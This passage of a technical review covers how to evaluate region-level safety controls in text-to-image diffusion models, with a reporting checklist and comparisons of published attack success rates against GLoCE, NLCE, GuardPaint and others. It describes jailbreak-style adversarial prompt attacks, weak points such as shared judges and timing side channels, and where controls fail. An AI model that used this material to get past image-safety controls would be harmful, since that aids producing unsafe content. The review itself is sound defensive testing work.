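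Region-level controls can also leave images that are unusually hard to judge. When Komaei Koma and colleagues added random noise to images, NudeNet's average confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.51 at a noise level of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.6, many of those images would pass, although a person might still see the nudity easily. A control that leaves grain, blur or distortion in the unsafe area could therefore seem to work better than it does. Paintings, cartoons and other stylized images also need a separate check, because a detector trained mostly on photographs may handle them differently.

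A judge that resembles the control's detector will tend to miss the same unsafe images, as with GuardPaint's auditor, which checks its own repairs. Komaei Koma and colleagues avoided this by using NudeNet during training and Open-NSFW2 for the main results. They also tested NudeNet in both roles. In that test, the new training cut ESD's failures by 56% and ACE's by 92%, compared with 61% and 88% under Open-NSFW2. Sharing a classifier therefore made little difference to the relative gains in this case, but the test used ordinary prompts. An attack aimed at the shared classifier could do much more damage.

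A safety control and the judge that scores its images can have different names but share an underlying model, so the judge may not be independent. *Disciplined Diffusion* uses CLIP to find the unsafe area, and the safety checker that judges some of its results is also built on CLIP. A tester should find out which models the control and the judge are built on, and choose a judge from a different model family.

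### Checking a sample by hand

The tester should check flagged and unflagged images separately. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 images. People check all 60 and confirm that 48 are unsafe. They also check 200 of the other 940, chosen at random, and find 4 unsafe images. That is 2%, which suggests the judge missed about 19 unsafe images among the 940, so the corrected ASR is (48 + 19)/1,000 = 6.7%.

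The corrected figure is close to the judge's 6.0% because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel. But four misses are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval for the rate of misses among unflagged images runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, which would put the corrected ASR between about 5.5% and 9.5%. If the claim depends on where in that range the true value lies, the tester should check more unflagged images.

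Two people should label each image independently, without knowing which control produced it, and a third can settle disagreements. They need a written definition of "unsafe" before they start. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a paper on testing language models, cites earlier work in which stricter criteria lowered the reported success rates of popular attacks. It also points out that people in different cultures can judge the same content differently, so the report should include the definition and how often the labelers disagreed.

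Each control needs its own sample, because blur or distortion can change the judge's error rate. Labelers should know what kind of images they will see and be free to stop. The five annotators in Komaei Koma and colleagues' study knew beforehand that the images might contain nudity and consented.

### Measures that only a region-level control needs

The ASR alone can't show whether a region-level control finds the right area or how much else it changes.

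Detector recall under attack is the share of the unsafe area that the mask covers:

recall = unsafe area inside the mask / total unsafe area

Successful suppression removes the area that the tester wants to measure, so the tester can run the control with detection on and suppression off, then compare its masks with hand-drawn ones. Only attacks that produce an unsafe image in this run should count. For a soft mask, the tester has to choose a strength above which a patch counts as covered, and should report recall at several strengths.

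A high average recall can hide unsafe areas that the detector missed completely. Suppose an image has two unsafe areas, one of 95 patches and one of 5. A mask that covers only the larger one has a recall of 95%, but the image is still unsafe. The tester should also report the share of unsafe areas that the detector found, which is 50% here.

The tester then needs to check the final image for unsafe content outside the mask. The amount found can differ from what one would expect from recall, because suppressing one area may change the rest of the composition, and the content could reappear elsewhere. Reporting unsafe content inside and outside the mask separately helps developers decide whether to improve suppression or detection.

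For harmless areas, the tester can compare the protected and unprotected images with LPIPS, leaving out the unsafe region. Shi and colleagues did this when they erased celebrities. A face detector found the target, a segmentation tool called SAM traced the outline, and they blanked out that area in both images before calculating

LPIPS outside the region = LPIPS(x · (1 − M), x′ · (1 − M))

Here x is the original image, x′ is the protected one, and M is 1 inside the target region and 0 elsewhere. NLCE changed the surroundings less than Safe Latent Diffusion did, and less than GLoCE did for two of the three celebrities.

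M should not come from the control under test, because a control with an oversized mask would then exclude most of the damage it did from the score. Blanking out the same area in both images makes that area identical, which tends to lower the score when the region is large, so the tester should also report the region's size.

LPIPS scores also depend on the reference image. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang and colleagues describe LPIPS as a comparison with the original model's output, but they report a score of 0.78 for the original model itself. An image compared with itself should score 0, so they must have used other reference images, perhaps photographs. Their method also scored 0.78, but because of this mismatch, the score doesn't show that the method left harmless images unchanged.

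To measure false alarms, the tester needs a set of harmless prompts, including some for things that can look like unsafe content, such as mannequins and chopped tomatoes. The high flag rates reported for *Disciplined Diffusion* came from sets of unsafe prompts, on which a control that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The tester should report the share of harmless prompts on which the control acts and how much of each image it changes. Kil and colleagues add that a low rate of unsafe images doesn't show that the images still match the prompts. A test such as TIFA can check this and would also catch some of the utility loss that CLIP score and FID miss.

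Finally, the tester should separate setup time from time per image. Shi and colleagues report that erasing ten concepts with NLCE takes 530 seconds in total, including the search for neighboring concepts, which the operator doesn't have to repeat for every request. Users notice the time per image, and the tester should measure it both when the control acts and when it doesn't. If the two times clearly differ, as with UVR's 25 and 21 seconds, someone could use the delay to guess when the control has acted, even though the service never refuses a request.

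### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The harms, the attacker's access and the number of tries per target |
| System | The base model, the control's version and thresholds, and the harms it guarded against |
| Attacks | Which were fixed and which adaptive, the search budget, and any runs that crashed |
| Baseline | Results for the base model on the same prompts and seeds |
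| Unit of success | The ASR per target, the ASR per image and the raw counts |
| Seeds | The number per prompt, how the tester chose them, and whether the attack had already used them |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval that treats targets or prompts, not images, as independent |
| Judge | Its name, version, threshold and categories, and whether it shares an underlying model with the control |
| Hand check | The definition of "unsafe", the sample sizes, and the false alarms and misses for each control |
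| Detection | Recall under attack, by area and by number of unsafe areas |
| Leftover content | Unsafe content inside the mask and outside it |
| Safe areas | LPIPS outside the region, the source of the mask and the region's size |
| Harmless prompts | How often the control acts, how much it changes, and whether the image still fits the prompt |
| Time | Setup time, time per image with and without intervention, and the hardware |

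## What the published robustness tests show

GLoCE, which has a gate on every patch, is one of the few region-level controls tested with a white-box attack. Most other results come from adversarial prompts made for a different system, or from ordinary prompts.

### GLoCE under two attacks

Lee and colleagues attacked GLoCE with Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts don't depend on the target model, and with the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk. They used the same settings as in their ordinary nudity test on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with NudeNet to detect nudity. The other five controls in the table are global erasure methods.

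| Control | ASR with Ring-A-Bell (%) | ASR with UnlearnDiffAtk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 80.85 | 97.89 |
| ESD | 61.70 | 76.05 |
| UCE | 35.46 | 79.58 |
| RECE | 13.38 | 65.46 |
| MACE | 4.26 | 66.90 |
| GLoCE | 0.00 | 39.44 |

In Lee and colleagues' tests, GLoCE did best against both attacks. Ring-A-Bell never got past it, but the white-box attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, succeeded about two times in five, so testing with Ring-A-Bell alone would have made GLoCE look impossible to bypass. The success rate against MACE rose even more, from 4% with Ring-A-Bell to 67% with UnlearnDiffAtk. Ring-A-Bell also succeeded three times as often against RECE as against MACE, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded almost equally often against both.

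The UnlearnDiffAtk results probably come from 142 prompts, since GLoCE's 39.44% is 56 out of 142 and MACE's 66.90% is 95 out of 142. Most of the Ring-A-Bell results fit 141 prompts instead, with MACE's 4.26% equal to 6 out of 141. On UnlearnDiffAtk, the Wilson intervals are 32% to 48% for GLoCE and 59% to 74% for MACE, so chance is an unlikely explanation for GLoCE's lead. On Ring-A-Bell, where the two methods differ by only six pictures, the intervals are 0% to 2.7% for GLoCE and 2.0% to 9.0% for MACE.

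RECE's figures don't fit the pattern. Its 13.38% matches 19 out of 142 but no whole number out of 141, and its 65.46% matches no whole number out of either total. Lee and colleagues may have taken both figures from an earlier paper, which would make the comparison with RECE less reliable than the one with MACE.

Their table also has no row for the unprotected model, so it doesn't show how often the prompts work without a defense. Shi and colleagues report that figure in their NLCE paper, for what seems to be nearly the same Ring-A-Bell test. Unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4 had an ASR of 83.10%, so ineffective prompts don't explain GLoCE's zero.

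A stronger attack might well do better than 39.44%. GLoCE's steep gate can leave a gradient-based search with no useful gradient to follow, and Lee and colleagues don't report a black-box search on the same targets, which would have been a useful check. NudeNet may also have missed some successes, as it often did with ESD's pictures in a later study. But customers of a hosted service have no access to gradients, so the figure is little help in estimating what they could do in a few dozen tries.

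The result also does not show which part of GLoCE failed. The gate may have stayed shut on patches that showed nudity, or it may have opened and put in a replacement that was still explicit. The gate values for the 56 successful attacks would show which happened, and so whether the developers should work on detection or suppression.

### How GLoCE compares with the best global controls

The five methods in Lee and colleagues' table do not include the global controls that best resist attacks. In a separate study, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 18.3% of the time against DES and 19.7% against AdvUnlearn, about half its rate against GLoCE. The two studies may have used different prompts and settings, so this doesn't prove that GLoCE is weaker than DES or AdvUnlearn, but the published figures give no reason to think it is stronger.

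Other controls also score at or near zero on Ring-A-Bell, as GLoCE does. Yousaf and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.0% for AdvUnlearn and 2.8% for DES on Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 98.1% for the unprotected model. Both controls scored 0.0% on prompts from P4D.

These comparisons between papers need some care because "Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion v1.4" is not the same test in every paper. The unprotected model's ASR was 83.1% in Shi and colleagues' paper, 94% in the AEGIS paper and 98.1% in Yousaf and colleagues'. This 15-point spread presumably comes from differences in prompt selection, seeds or judges. A gap of a few points between controls from different papers therefore means very little.

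### GLoCE on concepts with close relatives

GLoCE's result of zero was for nudity, with 12 modules running in parallel and a replacement five times as strong as the one Lee and colleagues used for celebrities. Shi and colleagues tested GLoCE on harder concepts and found that it erased them much less effectively, even without an attack. When GLoCE was set to erase ten dog breeds at once, a classifier still recognized the target breed in 78% of the pictures. With ten types of flower, it recognized the target in 80%.

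A stronger replacement probably wouldn't help much. In Lee and colleagues' own test with 50 celebrities, tripling the replacement strength only lowered the share of erased people who remained recognizable from 1.17% to 0.83%. It also lowered the share of other people who remained recognizable from 95.17% to 91.17%. For dogs and flowers, the problem is more likely the gate's threshold, and a stronger replacement has no effect in a patch where the gate stays shut.

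Shi and colleagues' results for artistic styles are harder to interpret. They asked GPT-5 to identify the style of each picture. It recognized Van Gogh's style in 95% of the unprotected model's pictures and 96% of GLoCE's. For the artist Kelly McKernan, the figure rose from 80% to 97% with GLoCE, which was meant to erase the style. But GLoCE's pictures had moved further from the artists' real work than those of almost any other method, as measured by LPIPS. So either GPT-5 was a poor judge here, or GLoCE changed the pictures a great deal without changing what makes the style recognizable.

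Shi and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method. They ran the baselines from public code with standard settings. Lee and colleagues had chosen separate settings for celebrities, nudity and styles, but published none for dogs or flowers, so GLoCE might do better if it were tuned for dog breeds. Even so, 78% is too high to ignore, and a low ASR for nudity may not carry over to a concept with many close relatives.

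### NLCE does worse than a global method

Shi and colleagues tested NLCE only with Ring-A-Bell. All six percentages they report are consistent with a set of 142 prompts, so we can estimate the underlying counts and calculate Wilson intervals from them.

| Control | ASR (%) | Likely count out of 142 | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.10 | 118 | 76–88 |
| ESD | 69.72 | 99 | 62–77 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 66.20 | 94 | 58–73 |
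| UCE | 33.10 | 47 | 26–41 |
| NLCE | 29.6 | 42 | 23–38 |
| RECE | 13.38 | 19 | 9–20 |

Shi and colleagues describe RECE, a global method that edits the model's weights, as only slightly more robust than NLCE. That undersells it. NLCE let through more than twice as many attacks, and the two intervals don't overlap. NLCE's lead over UCE, by contrast, is five pictures and could easily be chance. (RECE's 13.38% is also the exact figure in Lee and colleagues' table, so both papers may have copied it from the same place.)

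They defend NLCE by arguing that RECE damages other concepts. This is true for dogs, since after ten breeds were erased, the classifier recognized other breeds in 19.52% of RECE's pictures, compared with 91.90% of NLCE's. But Ring-A-Bell tested nudity erasure, where the two methods have similar CLIP scores on ordinary captions, 29.41 for RECE and 29.70 for NLCE. CLIP score can miss real losses, so RECE may still do more damage than these scores show. On the published evidence, though, an operator who only wants to stop nudity has good reason to choose RECE.

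The ranking was different without an attack. Shi and colleagues report that on I2P's ordinary prompts, NLCE removed more NudeNet detections than any of their baselines, including RECE. A developer who had compared NLCE and RECE only on I2P would have picked NLCE, even though it does worse against Ring-A-Bell.

NLCE's dependence on words may explain the reversal. Its two local stages act only if some token in the prompt still carries the erased concept, and Ring-A-Bell's prompts imply the concept without naming it. Tests of different settings hint at this dependence. On 400 high-risk I2P prompts, with the neighbor setting, g, at 0.5, lowering the cutoff for a suspicious token from 15 to 12 reduced detections from 79 to 67, so the stricter cutoff had been missing something even in ordinary prompts. Nobody has reported how often the local stages acted during the Ring-A-Bell test, and Shi and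 colleagues attacked only the complete control, so the local stages may have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

It isn't clear that NLCE can be strengthened simply by adjusting its settings. Shi and colleagues suggest removing more (a higher b) and restoring neighbors less (a lower g), but in the test on 400 prompts, b was already at 1, the top of its stated range. Lowering g from 1 to 0.5 reduced detections from 73 to 67, but lowering it to 0 raised them to 81.

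GLoCE's 0% and NLCE's 29.6% come from different papers, but UCE's results in those papers are only two points apart, which gives some support for comparing them. The difference may arise because a gate that reads image patches is harder to fool with disguised words than a map built from the prompt's tokens. Reading the image isn't necessary for a low rate on this attack, though, since MACE edits the whole model without a gate like GLoCE's and reached 4.26%.

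### Robustness claims without a reported attack

In the abstract of the April 2026 version of SafeCtrl, Zhang and colleagues claim "improved resilience against adversarial prompt attacks", but they don't name an attack or a baseline in the abstract or give a number. "Improved" could mean better than AdvUnlearn or better than Safe Latent Diffusion, which are very different achievements.

For the August 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues measured suppression on I2P's ordinary prompts, so the result provides very little evidence about attacks.

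Even the comparison with other controls on I2P is less reliable than it looks. SafeCtrl runs on Stable Diffusion v2.1, but the detection counts that Zhang and colleagues list for FMN, UCE and MACE are identical to those in Lee and colleagues' paper, which used v1.4. The base models themselves produced different numbers of detections, 586 for v2.1 and 743 for v1.4. SafeCtrl left 55 detections, or 9% of its base model's total, and MACE left 111, or 15%. SafeCtrl still does better than MACE, but by less than the raw counts imply, and GLoCE does better than both, leaving about 1%.

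Detect-and-Guide's main safety result also comes from I2P. Li and colleagues use a rule to skip very large regions, and unsafe close-ups might trigger it. An average over ordinary prompts doesn't show what happens in those cases.

### Disciplined Diffusion and SafeGen on released prompts

Disciplined Diffusion removed 96.7% to 99.7% of detected nudity across four prompt sets. SafeGen removed 92.7% to 99.4%. The standard image filter removed 71.2% to 74.7%.

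Disciplined Diffusion's advantage over the image filter is large, but its advantage over SafeGen varies. On the set where SafeGen reached 99.4%, Disciplined Diffusion can't have led by more than 0.3 points. One of the four sets, NSFW-56k, consists of sexually explicit prompts, so part of the range reflects open requests instead of disguised ones. In a separate comparison on adversarial prompts, the complete control removed 92.8%, which is below the main range.

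These are removal rates, and SafeGen's results show that a removal rate is a poor guide to ASR. When Huang and colleagues tested SafeGen for their work on AEGIS, the ASR was 23% for Ring-A-Bell and 24% for visual synonyms. Different prompts and a different judge probably account for some of the gap. But a control can remove over 90% of detections in one study and still fail on nearly a quarter of attacks in another. Disciplined Diffusion has a similar gap within a single paper, since Stable Diffusion's safety checker still flagged 18% to 24% of the pictures made from SneakyPrompt's prompts.

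Zhang and colleagues say their adversarial prompts come from datasets released in earlier work. Fixed prompts can't test one of their main arguments for the design, that an attacker learns less when the system doesn't refuse. Testing this requires a search that revises its prompts based on each image, and a comparison of its results against Disciplined Diffusion and an ordinary filter with the same number of tries.

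Such a search would also need to redefine success, counting an attack only if the returned picture is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues define an attack as finding the prompt that comes closest to the harmful aim while the filter still allows it. Disciplined Diffusion never refuses, so it allows every prompt, including a plain request for explicit content.

### GuardPaint and DTVI

GuardPaint, which audits and repaints the nearly finished picture, has been tested on a wider range of attacks and generators than any other control discussed here. Dhoot and colleagues used SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, and two attacks that reword the request with a language model, PGJ and DACA. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Testing PGJ and DACA matters because fluent rewordings got past a text classifier much more often than invented strings did in the tests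 on T2I-RiskyPrompt, and neither GLoCE nor NLCE has a published result against either attack.

The published tests of GuardPaint report lower attack success rates (ASR), expressed as changes relative to the unprotected model. These changes are hard to interpret without the remaining ASR for each attack and generator. A 40-point drop could take the ASR from 90% to 50% or from 45% to 5%, and an operator would judge those two results very differently.

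All five attacks use wording meant to hide an unsafe request. GuardPaint's auditor receives the prompt but mainly evaluates a decoded image, where the unsafe content may be obvious, so prompts like these are a fairly easy test of the auditor. A harder test would look for images that the auditor misclassifies, or for flagged images whose repairs all fail its checks, because GuardPaint then outputs the original. The auditor's training labels cover only nudity and violence, so good results in those categories wouldn't extend to self-harm or hateful images.

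*DTVI* (2026) presents a control that intervenes in two stages, on the text and on the image, and reports defense success rates of 94.43% and 88.56%. If defense success is the share of attempts that fail, the attack success rates are 5.57% and 11.44%. With independent attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success would pass 50% on the 13th attempt at the lower rate and on the sixth at the higher one. Because the reported rates cover both stages together, they don't show how much of the protection comes from the image stage. Using DTVI as evidence for acting on the image would require results with the text stage switched off.

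### The tests side by side

The table applies part of the reporting checklist to these controls. A dash means the point remains unclear. "One" under pictures per prompt is inferred from the percentages.

| Control | Adversarial result | Fixed or remade prompts | Access | Pictures per prompt | Mask or gate removed under attack? | Utility (base model in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLoCE | Ring-A-Bell 0.00% ASR; UnlearnDiffAtk 39.44% | Ring-A-Bell fixed; UnlearnDiffAtk normally remade | Text encoder; white-box | One | No | CLIP score 30.95 (31.34), FID 13.39 (14.04) |
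| NLCE | Ring-A-Bell 29.6% ASR | Fixed | Text encoder | One | No | CLIP score 29.70 |
| SafeCtrl | Claimed in the 2026 abstract, without figures | — | — | — | Only with ordinary prompts | CLIP score 31.30 (31.53), FID 15.18 (14.87) |
| Detect-and-Guide | Main result is on I2P, which isn't adversarial | Fixed | None needed | — | — | Match to prompt 0.72 (0.70) |
| Disciplined Diffusion | 96.7–99.7% of detected nudity removed | Fixed | Black-box | — | — | CLIP score 24.45 on harmless captions |
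| SafeGen | 92.7–99.4% removed on the same sets; 23–24% ASR in the AEGIS study | Fixed in the removal tests | — | — | — | Better CLIP score than AdvUnlearn |
| GuardPaint | Lower ASR across five attacks | — | Attacks work through the prompt | — | — | Little loss, according to its designers |
| DTVI | 94.43% and 88.56% defense success | — | — | — | — | — |

The rows can't be ranked against one another because they use different measures. GLoCE's row gives an attack success rate (ASR), Disciplined Diffusion's gives the share of detections removed, and DTVI's gives the share of attacks that failed. The utility figures aren't directly comparable either. Lee and colleagues report a CLIP score of 30.95 for RECE on COCO captions, while Shi and colleagues report 29.41 on what should be the same kind of test.

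GLoCE has the only white-box result in the table, and that result looks the worst in its row. The main difference from DTVI and Disciplined Diffusion may be that GLoCE's designers ran a harder attack and published the outcome, so the result alone does not show that GLoCE is less robust. Because harder tests can make a method look weaker, developers have some incentive to avoid them. Reviewers could remove that incentive by asking for the same pair of attacks in every paper.

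### Missing comparisons

The column on removing the mask is the most disappointing, because this comparison would show whether acting on regions contributes to robustness. ASCG, the classifier-guided control, is only a partial exception, because its mask also came with a stronger push inside the region. For GLoCE, a tester could easily make the comparison by running UnlearnDiffAtk on the same prompts twice, once with the gate working normally and once with every gate forced open.

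That comparison would need more prompts than these studies have used, though. Suppose the ASR were 39% with the gate and 29% without it. With 142 prompts in each run, the 95% margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about 11 points, so the result would be inconclusive. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 680 prompts per run. Pairing the results by prompt would reduce that number, since many prompts would have the same outcome in both runs.

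Another gap is the testing of newer generators. GLoCE's and NLCE's attack results come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and testers can't just reuse the old prompts on a current model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adapted Ring-A-Bell, an attack designed for an early Stable Diffusion, to run on newer diffusion models and on Infinity, a family of generators that build pictures by predicting one piece after another. Without protection, the adapted attack succeeded 58.08% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 56.34% on Infinity-8B. BLOCK, the control introduced in that paper, reduced these rates to 25.21% and 19.78%. UCE also lowered the rates, but by less.

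BLOCK had the lowest ASR on all four models in that comparison, but about one attack in four still succeeded against it on Stable Diffusion 3.5. GLoCE's result of zero may therefore not hold on a current generator. GLoCE does run on Stable Diffusion 3, but its published results on that model cover celebrities in ordinary prompts.

Inputs other than text prompts can also lead a model to produce an erased concept. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests concept erasure with several kinds of input and adds a region-level repair called IRECE. IRECE locates the erased concept at one chosen denoising step by combining cross-attention maps from the model's layers and applying a threshold. The maps come from the erased model in the white-box version and from a standard, unmodified model in the black-box version. The choice could matter because erasure may have changed how the erased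 model's attention responds to the concept. The adversarial results in the table cover only text inputs, so they don't apply to a service that also lets users upload a picture to edit.

Most of these figures come from tests on nudity, with one category enabled at a time. *Decoupled Safety Control* points out that many safeguards build both detection and correction around a single unsafe condition. If a prompt avoids triggering that condition, both can fail together. Tests with several harms active at once, including violence and scenes with no obvious unsafe object, would show whether region-level controls share this weakness.
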